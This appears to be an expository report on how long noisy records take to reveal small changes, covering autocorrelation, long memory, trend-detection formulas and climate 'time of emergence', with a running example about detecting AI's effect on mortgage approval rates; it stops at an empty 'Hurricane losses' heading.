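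Meng's effective sample size differs from the one based on the design effect. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the design-effect measure accounts for extra variance but not selection bias. A dataset with selection bias can therefore have a large effective size by that measure and a tiny one by Meng's.

Meng's measure can be too pessimistic for tracking changes. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this objection in a debate about a Facebook survey that collected about 250,000 US responses a week during the pandemic and overestimated vaccination. It argues that the data defect correlation leaves out errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for following trends. It estimates that the survey's effective size for deciding which areas need resources is thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week.

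The objection matters for small effects of AI if the bias changes at about the time of adoption. A constant bias cancels when an observer subtracts the "before" average from the "after" average. If a dataset covers 90% of mortgage applications, a shift of 0.01 in r moves the recorded approval rate by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as the AI system does in the example. A change to the rules on which lenders have to report, like the one in 2023, could plausibly cause such a shift.

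### When one year resembles the last

The common-shock formula treats each year's shock as independent of earlier ones, but many shocks last longer than a year. A housing slump, for example, can depress approvals for several years, so one low year tends to follow another. This correlation between a series and its own earlier values is called autocorrelation.

The simplest model is first-order autoregressive noise, or AR(1). Each year's deviation from the average equals φ times the previous year's deviation plus a fresh random disturbance. Neighbouring years then have correlation φ, years two apart have φ², and years j apart have φ to the power j. As with groups, the variance of an average over n years includes a contribution from every pair. In a long record, each year has neighbours on both sides, so the variance is

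σ²/n × [1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …)]

The series in parentheses sums to φ/(1−φ), so the whole bracket simplifies to (1+φ)/(1−φ). This inflation factor plays the same role as the design effect. It is 3 when φ is 0.5, 9 when φ is 0.8 and 19 when φ is 0.9, so a hundred years of data are equivalent to about 33, 11 and 5 independent years. In long records, the same factor applies to the variance of a fitted trend, as Matalas and Sankarasubramanian showed in *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (2003).

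The factor is smaller in short records, which have fewer pairs of widely separated values. Over ten years with φ = 0.9, it is about 7 instead of 19. This helps an observer little, because a short record also captures too little of the slow variation, which makes both σ and φ look smaller than they are.

The before-and-after comparison of approval rates had a standard error of 0.22 points, assuming independent years. If the autocorrelation φ were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.35 and the MDE would rise from 0.63 to 0.97 points. An observer who ignored the autocorrelation and kept the old cut-off of 0.44 points would get a false alarm about 21% of the time instead of 5%. The six approval rates from 2018 to 2023 give an estimated φ of −0.24, but the standard error of that estimate is about 0.4 and estimates from such short series tend to be too low, so 0.5 remains plausible.

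### Experiments that follow the same people over time

Autocorrelation also affects experiments that measure the same people, households or firms repeatedly. Researchers often analyse these by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the treated group with the change in the untreated group. Burlig and colleagues worked out how much power such experiments have when each unit's noise is correlated over time. With T periods before the treatment and T after it, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

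2σ²/T + (ψ_B + ψ_A)(T−1)/T − 2ψ_X

Here σ² is the variance of a unit's noise in one period. ψ_B is the average covariance between two different periods before the treatment, ψ_A is the same for two periods after it, and ψ_X is the average covariance between a period before and a period after. The standard formula, from a 2012 paper by David McKenzie, keeps only the first term. It allows for permanent differences, such as a household that always uses more electricity than its neighbours, but assumes that the remaining noise is independent from period to period.

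Because ψ_X enters with a minus sign, autocorrelation helps in short experiments. With one period on each side, the middle term disappears. A household that uses an unusually large amount of electricity this week will probably do so next week, and subtracting one week from the other removes much of that noise. In longer experiments, most "before" periods are far from most "after" periods, so ψ_X becomes small. The covariances within each side then dominate, and each extra period adds less information than an independent one would.

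The table applies the formula to AR(1) noise. It lists the number of units an experiment needs as a multiple of the number from the standard formula.

| Periods before and after | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

A researcher who ignores autocorrelation therefore recruits too many units for a short experiment and too few for a long one. Burlig and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of φ and length. When both planning and analysis ignored autocorrelation, the false alarm rate was about 20% with φ = 0.5 and more than five periods on each side. Using standard errors that allow for correlation within units brought the rate back to 5%, but with φ = 0.7 and more than ten periods on each side, experiments planned for 80% power had less than 32%.

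Burlig and colleagues found the same problem in real data. One dataset contained performance records for 79 call-centre workers at a Chinese company, collected before an experiment that randomly assigned employees to work at home or in the office. The researchers assigned made-up treatments to these workers and checked how often a test detected them. The estimated φ was 0.23, but with ten weeks of data before and after treatment, experiments sized by the standard formula for 80% power had only 51%. AR(1) noise with φ = 0.23 would have lowered power only to about 63%, so either the estimate was too low or the workers' good and bad spells lasted longer than the AR(1) model allows.

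The other dataset recorded the electricity use of 699 US households. To detect a 5% change in daily use with ten days of data before the change and ten after, the standard formula gave a sample size of 123 households, while the formula that allows for autocorrelation gave 374. Burlig and colleagues repeated the simulations with hourly, daily, weekly and monthly data. The standard formula and a version that assumed AR(1) noise both missed the intended power of 80% each time. Only calculations that used covariances estimated from the data achieved it.

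Adding periods can even make the estimate less precise. With φ = 0.9, the variance is about three and a half times larger with ten periods on each side of the start of treatment than with one. The extra data still contain information, but a comparison of simple averages gives distant periods as much weight as those next to the start. Adding 1% more units, by contrast, always lowers the MDE by about 0.5%. An observer of one national series can add periods but not units.

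### Long memory

The correlation in AR(1) noise fades quickly. Even with φ = 0.9, values 50 years apart have a correlation of about 0.005. In some series the correlation fades much more slowly, roughly as a power of the time between observations. Statisticians call this long memory and describe its strength by the Hurst coefficient, H, which is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as the memory becomes stronger.

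In the standard model, fractional Gaussian noise, the sum of n years has variance σ²n^(2H). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²n^(2H−2), so the effective sample size is n^(2−2H).

| H | What 100 years are worth | What 1,000 years are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

At H = 0.9, 100 years of data are equivalent to about 2.5 independent years, and another 900 years add only about 1.5 more. Halving the standard error would take about 1,000 times as many years, compared with four times as many for independent data.

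The correlation between neighbouring years does not show how much long memory reduces the effective sample size. At H = 0.9 that correlation is 0.74, but AR(1) noise with the same correlation would leave a century worth about 15 independent years, more than long memory does. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian compared fitted trends under the two kinds of noise, both with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years. With AR(1) noise, the variance of the trend was 2.9 times its value for independent data after 100 years and 3.0 times after 1,000. With long memory it was 5.1 times after 100 years and 19.8 times after 1,000, and it was still growing.

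Long memory also produces slow swings that look like trends. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, simulated series with no trend and tested them for one. At H = 0.85, a value within the range reported for rivers, the ordinary test gave a significant trend about half the time. A test that allowed for AR(1) noise did better, but its false-alarm rate was still about 25% at H = 0.9. Longer series, up to 2,000 observations, did not solve the problem. A test designed for long memory kept the false-alarm rate close to 5% and was only slightly less powerful than the ordinary test in series without long memory.

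Cohn and Lins then applied several tests to northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. All of them estimated a warming of about 0.005°C a year, but the P value depended on the assumed noise. It was about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ for independent years, 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for AR(1) noise, and about 0.07, which is not significant, for a combination of short and long memory. They thought there was overwhelming evidence that the planet had warmed, but that natural variation might explain it. However, their tests used only the temperature record, not the physical evidence about what causes warming.

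The record alone is often not enough to tell whether the noise has short or long memory. A rise over several decades could be a trend plus short-memory noise, or a slow swing in long-memory noise. Cohn and Lins cite a study of US rivers in which the records were so short that either kind of memory could explain the correlations. Even the 663-year record of the Nile, for which other researchers estimated H at 0.89, covers few century-long swings.

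Records of AI's effects will be much shorter than this for a long time. For outcomes that governments have tracked for decades, analysts can estimate the noise's memory from the years before AI came into use, when no AI effect could be mistaken for a slow swing. They have to assume that the noise has kept the same statistical properties since. Where no earlier record exists, they have to choose φ or H on other grounds, and that choice can determine whether a change is significant.

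## How many years a slow trend takes to become detectable

A longer record makes a growing effect easier to detect because it averages out more of the noise, as it does for a step change, and gives the effect time to grow. The number of years needed to detect a trend is therefore much less sensitive to its slope than one might expect from the sample-size formulas for fixed effects.

### Why the error of a slope shrinks so fast

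Suppose an observer has one value for each of n years, and each value is the sum of a starting level, a trend of b per year and independent noise with standard deviation σ. The usual way to estimate b is to fit a straight line by least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is a weighted sum of the yearly values. Each year's weight is proportional to its distance from the midpoint of the record, so the first and last years affect the slope most and years near the middle hardly affect it.

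The variance of the slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances from the midpoint. In a five-year record the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. For n years the sum is (n³−n)/12, so the standard error of the slope is

σ × √(12/(n³−n)) ≈ √12 × σ / n^(3/2)

The exponent is 3/2 because a longer record reduces the error in two ways. More observations divide the error by √n, as they would for an average. Spreading them over a longer period divides it by a further n, because an error of a given size in the yearly values tilts a long line less than a short one. Doubling the record therefore divides the error of a slope by 2.8, compared with 1.4 for an average.

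For 80% power, the true slope has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting b equal to 2.8 × √12 × σ / n^(3/2) and solving for n gives

n = (2.8 × √12 × σ/b)^(2/3) ≈ 4.5 × (σ/b)^(2/3)

Halving the trend multiplies the wait by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. A trend one-tenth as steep takes about 4.6 times as long.

Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, derived this relationship for wildlife surveys and applied it to aerial counts of Californian sea otters. The example shows how much the length of the record matters compared with the number of observations. If the population grows by 5% a year and surveyors fly twice in each survey year, they need eight annual surveys over seven years for a 95% chance of detecting the growth. If they fly only every third year, they need four surveys over nine years.

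### Steps and ramps compared

A step has no second benefit, because it stays the same size however long the observer waits. If it happens halfway through the record, the standard error of the before-and-after difference is 2σ/√n, and 80% power requires

n ≈ 31 × (σ/δ)²

As with sample sizes, halving the effect quadruples the time needed to detect it. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, found this pattern in simulated time series with an autocorrelation of 0.5. Detecting a step of 1.8 units with 80% power took 40 time points, and detecting one of 0.9 units took 160. In the 40-point series, a step of only 0.1 units gave a significant result 17% of the time, although the theoretical power is barely above 5%. Most of those results must be false alarms, probably because short series make the autocorrelation look weaker than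 it is.

In the lending example, where σ is 0.5 points, detecting a sudden fall of 0.1 points in the approval rate would take 784 years of data, half of them from before the change. Detecting a steady fall of 0.02 points a year would take about 39 years if the years are independent. By then the approval rate would be nearly 0.8 points lower, almost eight times the sudden fall.

If R is the total change over the record, detecting a ramp takes n ≈ 94 × (σ/R)² years, three times as many as a step of the same final size. A ramp's only advantage is that it keeps growing, and many ramps eventually stop growing. If lenders finished adopting the AI system after ten years, the approval rate would settle 0.2 points below its old level. The step formula would then apply, and even an observer who knew the old level exactly would need about 49 years of data at the new one.

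The shape of the change also determines which test to use. The EPA's *Minimum Detectable Change Analysis* (2011), US government guidance on monitoring water pollution, recommends a step model when farmers adopt pollution controls over a short period and a ramp model when adoption is gradual. Using the model that matches the real change makes the minimum detectable change as small as possible.

The power to detect a change in slope can rise quickly with more months of data, as an example from Beard and colleagues shows. Scotland introduced a minimum price for alcohol in May 2018, and the researchers simulated monthly hospital admissions due to alcohol, with 160 months of data before the policy and 20 after. This design had 80% power if the policy lowered admissions by a further 2.3 per 100,000 people each month. Beard and colleagues call this consistent with the observed effects of the policy,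 but they also put the observed reduction at only about 1.3 a month, for which the power would be roughly 35%. By the n^(3/2) rule, extending the period after the policy from 20 months to about 29 would restore the power to 80%. For a step change that fell short of the detectable size by the same proportion, that period would have to be more than 60 months.

### A formula for monthly records

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for planning environmental monitoring that allows for autocorrelation. With monthly data, the number of years needed for a 90% chance of detecting a trend is

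n* = [3.3 × σ/|b| × √((1+φ)/(1−φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the monthly values after removing the seasonal cycle, φ is the correlation between neighbouring months, and b is the trend per year. The 3.3 is the sum of 2 (the cut-off for significance, rounded up from 1.96) and 1.3 (for 90% power). The square root contains the inflation factor for AR(1) noise.

The table gives some of the paper's results in years. Noise and trends are percentages of the average value.

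| Monthly noise | Trend per decade | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| 2% | 1% | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 1% | 47.8 | 68.7 | 98.7 |

The second and third rows are identical because only the ratio of noise to trend matters. At φ = 0.5, autocorrelation triples the variance of the slope but lengthens the wait by only about 44%, because extra years reduce the error so quickly. An analyst who ignored that autocorrelation would still underestimate the wait in the second row by seven years.

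Real records differ widely in noise and memory. For ground-level ozone, a trend of 5% per decade would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania, where the monthly noise is 3.4%, and about 56 years in Samoa, where it is 29.4%. *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends* (White, 2019) examined 822 vertebrate populations and found that 72% of the series needed at least ten years of continuous monitoring for high power.

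A trend can take longer to detect at a station with less noise if the trend there is also smaller. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 US stations that measured ultraviolet radiation. Tucson had less noise than Detroit, and a trend of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect there, compared with 20 in Detroit. But ozone had thinned less over Tucson, so the researchers expected a trend of 1.9% per decade there and 3.2% in Detroit. Detecting these expected trends would take 30 years in Tucson and 26 in Detroit. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the expected trend was 0.6% per decade, detection would take 97 years.

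### Yearly data need a larger constant

The standard error of a slope contains a factor of √12, but the formula for monthly data does not, because having twelve observations a year instead of one divides the error by √12 and the two factors cancel. Applying the formula to yearly data requires putting √12 back inside the bracket, which makes the detection time about 2.3 times as long. With independent yearly noise of 10% and a trend of 5% per decade, the correct answer is 37 years, while the monthly formula would give 16.

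Monthly and yearly data give the same detection time if the monthly values are independent. If those values have a standard deviation of 10%, their yearly averages have a standard deviation of 10%/√12, or 2.9%. Putting 2.9% into the formula for yearly data gives 16.3 years, the same as the monthly calculation. The apparent 2.3-fold speedup from monthly data comes from combining the noise of one kind of record with the constant for the other.

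The autocorrelation also has to match the record's time step. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, neighbouring yearly averages have a correlation of only about 0.06. A correlation of 0.5 between yearly averages means that disturbances last for years, so the correlation between neighbouring months would be much closer to 1.

The constant that multiplies (σ/b)^(2/3) also depends on power. The table gives its values for independent noise, with b measured per year and a cut-off of 2 standard errors.

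| Power | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.1 |

With the exact cut-off of 1.96, the yearly constant for 80% power is the 4.5 derived above.

### A date when half of all records would still miss the trend

The yearly constant for 50% power appears in a formula that climate scientists use to estimate when warming becomes distinguishable from natural variability. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, define the date as the point where the trend equals its own 95% margin of error. For independent yearly data this gives

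T = 3.6 × (σ/b)^(2/3)

At that date the true slope is about two standard errors above zero. Estimates from different possible histories would form a bell curve around it, and only about 2.5% of them would fall below zero and show a trend in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues checked this with 30 runs of one climate model that had the same greenhouse gas emissions and other external influences, and differed only in the model's natural variability. For each place on land, they found the first year from which at least 29 of the 30 runs showed a trend since 1970 with the same sign as the average of all the runs. The maps closely matched those calculated from the formula, which is good evidence that the formula's assumptions hold for the model's temperatures over those 45 years.

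An observer with one record would have only a 50% chance of finding a significant trend by that date, because the true slope sits exactly on the cut-off for significance and half of all records would give a smaller estimate. The estimates would range from about zero to twice the true slope, and the significant ones would be about 40% too steep on average. Testing the record again every year and stopping at the first significant result would also raise the false alarm rate above the nominal 5%.

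The EPA guidance uses the same 50% standard. In one example, a monitoring team takes 52 weekly water samples before farmers adopt pollution controls and 52 after. The average concentration before the change is 36.9 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 21.2. In a one-sided test, the minimum detectable change is 6.9 milligrams per litre, a reduction of 19%. If the controls really lowered pollution by 19%, the team would miss it half the time. The reduction would have to be about 28% for the test to have 80% power.

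Li and colleagues report that London winters warmed by 0.02°C a year in the model, with noise of 0.6°C and almost no autocorrelation, and that the trend took 41 years to become significant. Those figures give a ratio of noise to trend (σ/b) of 30, for which the formula gives only about 35 years. Rounding probably explains the gap. Li and colleagues also calculate that the accumulated warming would take 74 years to reach twice the noise, which implies a σ/b of 37. A trend of 0.016°C a year would give about that ratio and would round to 0.02. With a σ/b of 37, the formula gives 40 years, close to the reported 41.

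If the trend continued at the same rate, an observer in London would need about 51 years to detect it with 80% power and 56 years with 90%. Counting from 1970, the observer would have an even chance of detecting the trend by 2011 and a 90% chance by 2026. Published detection times for the same place and data can therefore differ by 15 years if researchers choose different levels of power.

The formula also requires a roughly straight trend. Li and colleagues chose the period from 1970 to 2015 partly for this reason. Over the model's full run from 1920 to 2100, the rate of global warming rises from almost zero in the mid-twentieth century to about 0.5°C per decade near the end of the twenty-first.

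### When the instrument changes partway through

Long records are rarely uniform. Recorded values can jump by an unknown amount when an observer replaces an instrument, moves a station or changes the calibration, a problem Weatherhead and colleagues examined. Lending statistics have similar breaks when regulators change which lenders have to report.

An analyst who knows the date of the jump can estimate its size along with the trend, but this makes the trend less certain. Suppose the jump comes exactly halfway. The difference in level between the two halves no longer says anything about the trend, because it could be due to the jump, so the analyst has to rely on the slope within each half. A half-length record has a slope error 2.8 times as large, and averaging the two slopes divides it by √2, which leaves an error twice that of an unbroken record. In general, if a share τ of the data comes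 before the jump, the error grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − 3τ(1−τ))

A jump halfway through the record doubles the standard error of the trend, which multiplies the detection time by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. For ultraviolet radiation with a trend of 1% a year, monthly noise of 10% and autocorrelation φ = 0.2, the detection time rises from 11.9 years to 18.9. If the jump comes a quarter or three-quarters of the way through, it rises to 15.7 years.

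Ignoring the jump is worse, because it then biases the estimated trend. In the ultraviolet record from Albuquerque, a line fitted without a jump fell by a significant 0.85% a year, with a standard error of 0.21. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a jump in September 1986, they estimated a sudden drop of 9.3% and a trend of +0.10% a year, which was not significant, with a standard error of 0.32. They did not know what had caused the drop.

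Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while measures the jump directly, which reduces the error it adds to the trend. In a ten-year record with φ = 0.5 and a jump halfway through, the trend's error is 1.8 times that of an unbroken record if the size of the jump is unknown, but only 1.2 times if the overlap measures the jump to within about a third of the size of each month's new random disturbance.

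Ordinary measurement error matters less when natural variability is large. In *Climate Signal Detection Times and Constraints on Climate Benchmark Accuracy Requirements*, Leroy, Anderson and Ohring (2008) concluded that designers of climate satellites should set accuracy requirements relative to natural variability. If the measurement error is half as large as the natural variability and persists for as long, it raises the total noise by 12% and the detection time by about 8%.

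### How uncertain the forecast itself is

To forecast a detection time, a planner needs values for σ and φ, and usually has to estimate them from a short record. Weatherhead and colleagues say that a few years of monthly data are enough to estimate σ fairly well, but that φ takes much longer. They give an approximate 95% range for the forecast, found by dividing and multiplying it by e^B, where M is the number of months in the record and

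B = 4/(3√M) × √((1+φ)/(1−φ))

Their example is the total amount of ozone above Tateno in Japan, with noise of 3.1%, a trend of 0.3% a year and an estimated φ of 0.32. The formula gives a detection time of 13.6 years. If the estimate of φ came from two years of data, B would be 0.38 and the range would be 9 to 20 years. Five years of data would narrow it to between 11 and 17 years.

B depends on the number of observations, so a planner with yearly data would need 24 years of data to get even the wider of these ranges. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about the trend itself. If the true trend at Tateno were half as steep as assumed, the forecast would rise from 13.6 years to about 22, beyond the top of the wider range.

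All these forecasts assume AR(1) noise, in which correlations fade quickly. McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, developed methods for calculating the power to detect steps and ramps in series with either short or long memory. The type of memory changes how detection time scales with the size of the effect. With a Hurst coefficient of H, the error of a slope falls as n^(H−2), so the detection time grows as (σ/b)^(1/(2−H)). At H = 0.9, a trend one-tenth as steep takes about eight times as long to detect, compared with 4.6 times for short memory. The difference is much larger for steps, because the error of a before-and-after difference falls only as n^(H−1). At H = 0.9, a step half as large takes about 1,000 times as long to detect, compared with four times for short memory.

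## Time of emergence in climate science

In climate science, the time of emergence is the date when a change becomes large compared with the ordinary variation that people and ecosystems are used to. This is not the same as the date when a test would detect the change. *Time of emergence of climate signals* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2012) defines it as the first year in which the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) passes a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2. The signal is the expected change in local temperature since a reference period, and the noise is the year-to-year standard deviation of that temperature in a simulated climate without human influence. If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, an average year at an S/N of 1 is warmer than about 84% of years in the old climate, and an average year at an S/N of 2 is warmer than about 98%.

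Hawkins and Sutton use the ratio because natural and human systems cope with the usual local variation, so major impacts are most likely once a change goes beyond it. They cite a study of crop yields in which uncertainty about future temperature often mattered more than uncertainty about rainfall, because temperature is projected to move much further than rainfall outside the range that crops are used to.

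### Estimating signal and noise from climate models

Hawkins and Sutton used 15 global climate models, with one run of each from 1950 to 2099 for each of three scenarios of future emissions. Each run mixes the effect of greenhouse gases with natural variability. To separate them, the researchers first fitted a smooth curve to the run's global average temperature, which removes most of the year-to-year variation. They then fitted a straight-line relationship between this curve and the temperature in each grid square. The signal in year t is

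S(t) = a × T(t) + c

Here T(t) is the smoothed global temperature, and a is the local warming per degree of global warming. Hawkins and Sutton measured all changes relative to the 1986 to 2005 average.

The method assumes that local temperature changes in proportion to global temperature. This assumption has worked well for the past but could fail if air pollution and greenhouse gases stop changing together. Across ten runs of a single model, the emergence dates had a standard deviation of less than three years in each of three test regions, so using only one run per model adds little error.

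Hawkins and Sutton defined the noise as the standard deviation of yearly or half-yearly averages in each model's control run, which simulates the climate before industrialisation. They then found the emergence date for each model separately. An earlier study had counted disagreement between models as part of the noise. Hawkins and Sutton treated this disagreement separately because, unlike natural variability, it is not a property of the climate.

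### Early emergence in the tropics

Under one emissions scenario, the S/N in the median model reached 1 in many tropical regions within a decade of the paper's publication, and 2 before 2030. Outside the tropics, emergence came several decades later, and many places did not reach an S/N of 2 until after 2060.

The tropics warm less than high latitudes, but their temperatures also vary much less from year to year. Li and colleagues estimated the noise from October to March at 0.2°C near Jakarta and 2°C in central Siberia, so Siberia would have to warm ten times as fast as Jakarta for its warming to emerge at the same time. *Changes to population-based emergence of climate change from CMIP5 to CMIP6* (Douglas, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) found that a newer generation of models also projects the earliest emergence at low latitudes, whatever the emissions pathway.

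Estimated dates of emergence are very uncertain. In each of the three land regions that Hawkins and Sutton examined, the models' dates spanned at least 30 years, and in some cases 60. The models differ in both signal and noise. In some high-latitude regions their signals for 2040 differ by more than 3°C, and in some places their noise differs by a factor of three. Neither giving every model the same noise nor giving them all the same signal consistently narrowed the range of dates.

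The models also overestimate natural variability in northern regions outside the tropics by up to 20%, which makes the estimated dates there too late. Because climate models share many assumptions, 15 of them probably do not cover the full range of possible dates.

Lower emissions delay emergence and make its date less certain. When temperature rises slowly, so does S/N, and a small difference in signal or noise then changes the date at which S/N crosses the threshold by many years. The same would be true of any slowly growing effect.

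### Rival definitions

*Chapter 1* of the 2021 assessment by the IPCC, the UN climate panel, describes emergence as the point when a change becomes larger than natural or internal variations. It advises authors to state the threshold they used, such as a signal-to-noise ratio above 2. The assessment also gives a broader definition, which The Honest Broker's *It's Later Than You Think* (2024) quotes. By this definition, a signal can also emerge when the outcome's whole probability distribution becomes significantly different from that of a reference period.

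Researchers use at least five definitions of time of emergence, which can give very different dates for the same data. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) compares emergence dates from a climate model with those from a statistical imitation of it, and calls the definition it uses "somewhat arbitrary".

**A fixed S/N threshold.** Li and colleagues say that thresholds generally lie between 1 and 3 and do not correspond to any particular level of statistical significance. When a reader asked whether the signal should exceed twice the noise to be significant, Hawkins replied in *Time of emergence of a warming signal* that the choice was about where a change might start to have larger impacts, not necessarily about detecting it.

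**A significant trend.** Li and colleagues prefer this definition, which, unlike a fixed threshold, takes the length of the record into account.

A researcher can also compare the average of an early period with that of a later one. For a linear trend with independent noise, this is nearly as sensitive as fitting a line. Comparing the first and last thirds of the record takes about 4% longer to reach significance than fitting a line, and comparing the two halves takes about 10% longer. The result depends on which periods the researcher chooses.

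**A difference between whole distributions.** The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can pick up a change in variability even when the average stays the same. Pohl, Grenier and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging climate signals in the Lena River catchment*, instead measure emergence on a continuous scale from 0% to 100%. If R(x) is the distribution in the reference period and Q(x) the distribution in a later period, their measure is

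√(1 − ∫ √(Q(x) R(x)) dx)

The measure is 0% when the distributions are identical and 100% when they do not overlap. For two bell curves of equal width, an S/N of 1 corresponds to 34% and an S/N of 2 to 63%. In the Lena catchment in Siberia, temperature emergence had reached 50% to 60% by 2004, which corresponds to an S/N of about 1.5 to 1.9 under the same assumption. Pohl and colleagues compared periods of only 21 years, and with so few values the measure would be somewhat above zero even if nothing had changed.

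Many researchers also require permanent exceedance, meaning that the signal must stay above the threshold once it has crossed. This guards against false alarms from a run of warm years, but an observer cannot know at the time whether a crossing will last. If the crossing occurs near the end of a record, there are few later years of data to check it against.

Researchers also differ in what they count as the normal range. Some use the full range of values in the reference period instead of its standard deviation, and that range widens as the period gets longer. With independent bell-curve noise, the highest value in 20 years is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the highest in 100 years.

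### How 20-year averages bring the date forward

Some earlier studies measured noise by the standard deviation of 20-year averages. If years are independent, this is σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, so a steady ramp reaches any given S/N about 4.5 times sooner than it would with single-year noise. For example, a ramp that takes 50 years to equal the noise of single years takes about 11 years to equal the noise of 20-year averages. The difference is smaller in the real climate, because slow natural swings do not average out over 20 years.

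Hawkins and Sutton used year-to-year noise, although they knew it gives later dates of emergence, because they considered it more relevant to adaptation. Farmers, for example, have to cope with conditions in individual years rather than a 20-year average.

To map changes in rainfall, the IPCC divided the change between two 20-year averages by √2 × 1.645 times the standard deviation of 20-year averages. The √2 allows for noise in both periods, and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test. If years are independent, a change passes this test when it exceeds 0.52 times the standard deviation of annual rainfall.

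### Detectable before leaving the normal range

The difference between an S/N threshold and a significance test is easiest to work out for a ramp of b per year in annual data with independent noise. After n years the accumulated change is bn, so S/N reaches k after kσ/b years. By the formula in the previous section, the trend equals its own 95% margin of error after about 3.6 × (σ/b)^(2/3) years. The two dates coincide when

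σ/b = (3.6/k)³

Significance and emergence coincide when σ/b is about 47 for an S/N of 1 and about 6 for an S/N of 2. When σ/b is larger, because the trend is slower or the noise greater, the trend becomes significant before it emerges. The table gives the dates in years from the start of the ramp.

| σ/b | S/N reaches 1 | Trend equals its 95% margin | 80% power to detect the trend | S/N reaches 2 |
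|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 62 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 78 | 98 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 123 | 156 | 400 |

The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) compares the accumulated change with the noise of a single year. Unlike the error of a fitted trend, this noise does not shrink as the record gets longer, so a slow trend can be statistically detectable long before the change exceeds the normal range of year-to-year variation.

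With a steep trend, S/N can pass 1 before there are enough years of data for a reliable test. In the lending example with gradual adoption, σ/b is 0.5/0.02 = 25, so S/N reaches 1 after 25 years, but a test at that point would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the trend.

The crossover values of 47 and 6 assume 50% power. Requiring 80% power raises them to about 94 and 12. Autocorrelation also raises them, because it delays significance without changing the date when S/N passes a threshold. With φ = 0.5, the values for 50% power become about 140 and 17.

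People have misread the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which contains a table of when various kinds of climate change emerge, by confusing emergence with detection. Skeptical Science's *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution* explains that a missing entry for some kind of extreme weather does not mean that scientists have failed to detect a change in it or to link it to human activity. The IPCC defines detection separately, as showing that a change would be unlikely to arise from internal variability alone, for instance with a probability below 10%.

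### Where warming has already emerged

Observed temperatures broadly confirm the pattern in the models. A 2014 post on Climate Lab Book, Hawkins's blog, fitted a smooth curve to temperatures since 1900 and found the year when the change permanently exceeded the remaining noise. The signal emerged first in the tropics, in the 1980s, and then in most of the Arctic in the 1990s. In other regions it emerged in the 2000s or had not yet emerged.

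The signal emerged more than a decade apart in some neighbouring areas because of chance fluctuations. Using a different smooth curve also made some emergence dates earlier and others later. Hawkins notes that the method assumes the smooth curve is the signal and does not identify the signal's cause.

*Early and widespread emergence of regional warming* (Shaw and Lenssen, 2025) used a stricter method that combines a trend test with permanent exceedance. For each region, Shaw and Lenssen fitted a line to the first three years of consistent data in the twentieth century, then refitted it as they added one year at a time. They compared each trend with trends of the same length in simulations of the pre-industrial climate. They considered warming to have emerged once the observed trend rose above the 95% range of the simulated trends and stayed there.

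Shaw and Lenssen also allowed for errors in the temperature record. They used two datasets, each with 200 equally likely reconstructions of past temperatures, and four climate models, which gave 1,600 estimates of when warming emerged in each region. They counted warming as emerged only when 95% of the estimates agreed. By this standard, it had emerged over more than half of the world's land by 2000 and more than 90% by 2020.

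Those figures are for large regions. On a five-degree grid, where natural variability is greater, warming has emerged over 74% of land. In the regional analysis, uncertainty in the data and models delayed emergence by more than ten years over three quarters of land.

Poor data can cancel the advantage of low natural variability. The climate signal emerged by 1950 in parts of the Brazilian coast that have good records. It emerged decades later in the nearby Amazon, where uncertain observations delayed it by more than 25 years. The longest delays were generally in the Global South, where there are fewer measurements.

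The required level of confidence can also change where a signal appears to have emerged. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) examines when local warming began to speed up. Large parts of the globe reach a 50% probability of acceleration relatively early. At a 90% threshold, acceleration emerges later and over a smaller area, with the earliest and strongest signals in parts of the high latitudes.

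### Hurricane losses

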